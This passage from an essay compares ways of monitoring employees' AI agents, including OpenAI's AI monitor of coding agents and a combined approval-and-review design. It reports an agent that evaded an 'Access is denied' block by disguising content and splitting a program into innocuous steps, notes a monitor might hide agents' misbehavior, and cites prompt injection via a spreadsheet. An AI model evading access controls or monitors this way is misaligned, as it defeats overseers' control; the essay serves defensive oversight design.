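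Microsoft sells tools for this, and Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced more of them nine days later. But Nadella's argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's products. He would contain every model from the start, however well it had behaved. A company could similarly limit what any employee's agent can do alone, and it would then have less need for risk scores to guess which employees to distrust.

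The comparison with human insiders has limits because a careless employee mostly affects her own work, while a fault in a model can appear in thousands of colleagues' agents on the same day. A company that finds such a fault should check every agent that uses the model.

### Software that reads everything

The case for risk scores depends on analysts not having time to read every log. OpenAI has largely removed this limit for its own coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that an AI monitor covers more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, the monitor reviews the messages and the agent's reasoning and tool use, rates any problem by type and severity, and sends suspicious cases to people.

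In five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, or seven a day, raised moderate alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest alert level. If people had read 20 million sessions at five minutes each, OpenAI would have needed about 2,000 full-time reviewers for those five months.

Nobody knows how many problems the monitor missed. It flagged every session that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. It also got a perfect result in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code, although OpenAI says this is easier in several respects than monitoring real work. Because the monitor is itself an OpenAI model, it may share the agents' faults or even hide their misbehavior. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company therefore has several models, including older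 ones, read each session. OpenAI didn't discover its agent's June cryptocurrency payment until September, though the monitor may not have covered that test.

One alert was about an agent that got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent disguised suspicious content and built a program in small pieces so that no single step looked dangerous, then switched to a permitted method. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the wording of its instructions to the agent, and changing that wording made such incidents less frequent for everyone. Adding the alert to the employee's risk score instead would have blamed the employee and left the wording unchanged.

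This kind of monitor is less suited to catching dishonest employees, because it looks for actions that conflict with the user's intentions or the company's rules. If a salesperson who is allowed to export the customer list uses the agent to export it for a competitor, the export conflicts with neither. The log looks the same as it would for an honest colleague's export, so only information from outside the log could distinguish the two.

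Monitoring of this kind may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by AISI, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

The more false alarms cheap reading of sessions produces, the less it weakens the case for risk scores. In the company where 10,000 employees each run 500 sessions a year, one alert per 20,000 sessions would mean about five alerts a week. Analysts could read them all, so they wouldn't need a score to choose among them. With one alert per 1,000 sessions, they would get almost 100 a week, and the order in which they read them would matter.

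Having software read everybody's conversations with their agents also intrudes on their privacy. OpenAI argues that its design limits this intrusion because people see only the sessions that look problematic. An employee may still object less to software that reads everyone's logs than to an analyst who repeatedly reads hers.

### Specific evidence about a person

If the security team has confirmed that a thief has someone's password, or has seen that person send company files to a personal account, the company should monitor the person's agent more closely in its next session. It can use such a fact directly, without turning it into a general score. The record would state what happened and when, who confirmed it, and the date it stops affecting monitoring.

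In the example of Maya and David in Mimecast's *Data Compliance & Governance*, David's file transfers are reason enough for an analyst to read his agent's log. A risk score would only mix the transfers with weaker signals, such as a poor performance review. If some of the files were David's own tax forms, he could say so and the analyst could check.

A specific fact also shows when to stop the extra monitoring. After a password theft, it can end once the security team is sure the thief no longer has access, whereas a general risk score might stay high.

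This approach would miss most people who do harm, because there is usually no such evidence against them beforehand. Suppose the company has confirmed evidence about 23 people, and three of them are among the ten who will do harm this year. About 13% of the people on this list will do harm, compared with 1.6% of those with high scores, but the high-score group includes eight of the ten. In the October 2026 theft from Binance, the hackers reached the AI tool through malware on the engineer's computer. Security software didn't detect the malware, so the company had no confirmed evidence about him.

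If an open investigation into a person can lead to closer monitoring of their agent, the company should require evidence of something the person did or something that happened to their account before opening one. If a high score were enough, the score would still indirectly decide how closely the agent is monitored. Each investigation should also have a deadline, because investigations can stall, as cases at the US Commerce Department did.

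### A combined design

A company could combine these methods so that each covers some of what the others miss. It would record every agent's actions in full, and software would read all the records, preferably using a different model from the one that runs the agents.

The company would choose which actions to hold for approval based on what each action does. Sending data outside the company, permanently deleting data and exporting a whole database would all need a second person's consent, whoever deployed the agent. Smaller transfers would also need consent if the agent had unusually wide access or its underlying model had changed in the past week.

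Analysts would spend a fixed share of their time, perhaps a fifth, reviewing sessions chosen at random. This would give every agent some chance of review and help show how many common violations the software misses. Analysts would spend the rest of their time on the software's alerts, starting with the most serious.

Evidence about a person would affect only the order of this queue. A confirmed file transfer might move an employee's sessions forward for 30 days, but she wouldn't have to wait for approvals that her colleagues don't need. Sessions moved forward for this reason shouldn't fill the whole queue, because under the square-root rule, review rates should differ only moderately between people. The company would still lock a stolen account at once, but only until it returned the account to its owner.

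### Maya's and David's agents

Under pure score-based monitoring, both agents pull the customer records, but only David's session goes to an analyst. If the company also uses scores for holds, David has to wait while Maya's export goes straight through. This works well if David is stealing. But if Maya's agent is following instructions hidden in a spreadsheet to send the records to an outsider, no analyst reviews the export because her history is clean.

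Under the combined design, the company holds both exports because both involve the whole database. For each one, the reviewer sees the agent's instructions, the records it would export and where they would go. Maya needs the records for a quarterly forecast and they will stay in a finance folder, so the reviewer approves the export within minutes. David says he is planning sales territories, which doesn't require phone numbers or email addresses, so the reviewer approves a version without them.

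The reviewer doesn't know about David's earlier file transfers. If the reviewer knew, David could face questions that nobody asks Maya, even if the transfers were innocent. A security manager might still object to this, since the transfers make theft more likely, but the design relies on two other protections. If David's agent tries to send the records to his personal account, the company holds that action too. And if an analyst confirmed the transfers on 3 November, David's sessions stay near the front of the queue until 3 December, so someone will probably read this session soon.

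If a thief has stolen Maya's password, her low score helps the thief, but the combined design still holds the export. The reviewer phones Maya to ask what the export is for, and she says she never requested it. A message to her account wouldn't have worked, because the thief would have answered it.

The combined design can still miss a patient thief. If David waits until 4 December and then has his agent copy a few useful records a day, he may stay below every limit, and only the monitoring software or a random review could catch him. A score based on a longer period would have a better chance of catching him.

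### How much each design catches

Pure score-based monitoring and the combined design would catch different harms in the company of 10,000. Suppose the five harmful people who don't export the whole database take data in small steps. Under either design, analysts can read 508 people's logs in a year and recognise any theft recorded in them. For simplicity, assume the monitoring software detects nothing.

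Monitoring by score alone finds eight of the ten harmful people and stops one of the 20 bad exports by misdirected or mistaken agents. The combined design stops all five malicious exports and all 20 of the agents' bad ones. Its analysts also read the logs of the 23 people with evidence against them and 485 others chosen at random, and find on average fewer than two of the remaining five thieves. The combined design therefore finds about seven of the ten harmful people, one fewer than monitoring by score alone, but stops 19 more of the agents' bad exports. It also takes about 124 more hours of review a year.

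The table compares all the designs by the kinds of harm they catch, how they burden harmless employees, and how easily an employee can challenge a mistake.

| What decides the monitoring | Harms caught | Burden on harmless staff | Ease of contesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score alone | Many malicious or careless people; few agent errors | Falls repeatedly on the same people | Hard, because she has to dispute a prediction |
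| The action | Large or irreversible harm from any source; misses small steps | Short waits for anyone who does the same thing | Easy, because she can explain the task |
| The agent's access and record | Failures of powerful or recently changed agents; misses theft through permitted access | Falls on people whose jobs need powerful agents | Fairly easy, because the company can retest the agent |
| Software that reads everything | Whatever the software recognises; the share it misses is unknown | No waiting, but less privacy for everyone | Fairly easy, because the log shows what happened |
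| Specific evidence about a person | Repeated misconduct and known thefts of accounts; misses first offences | Falls on very few people | Fairly easy, because she can dispute a dated event |
| Combined design | Most large harms from any source; misses some patient thieves | Short waits by action; a few people's logs read sooner | Easy for holds, fairly easy for evidence |

On paper, a company could do better still by keeping the combined design's holds and using the risk score to order the queue. It would then find nine of the ten harmful people instead of seven, provided the score picked out 80% of harmful people and flagged only 5% of the rest. If the score picked out 40% of harmful people, the company would find seven, about as many as without it. Few companies would see enough cases to learn how accurate their score was.
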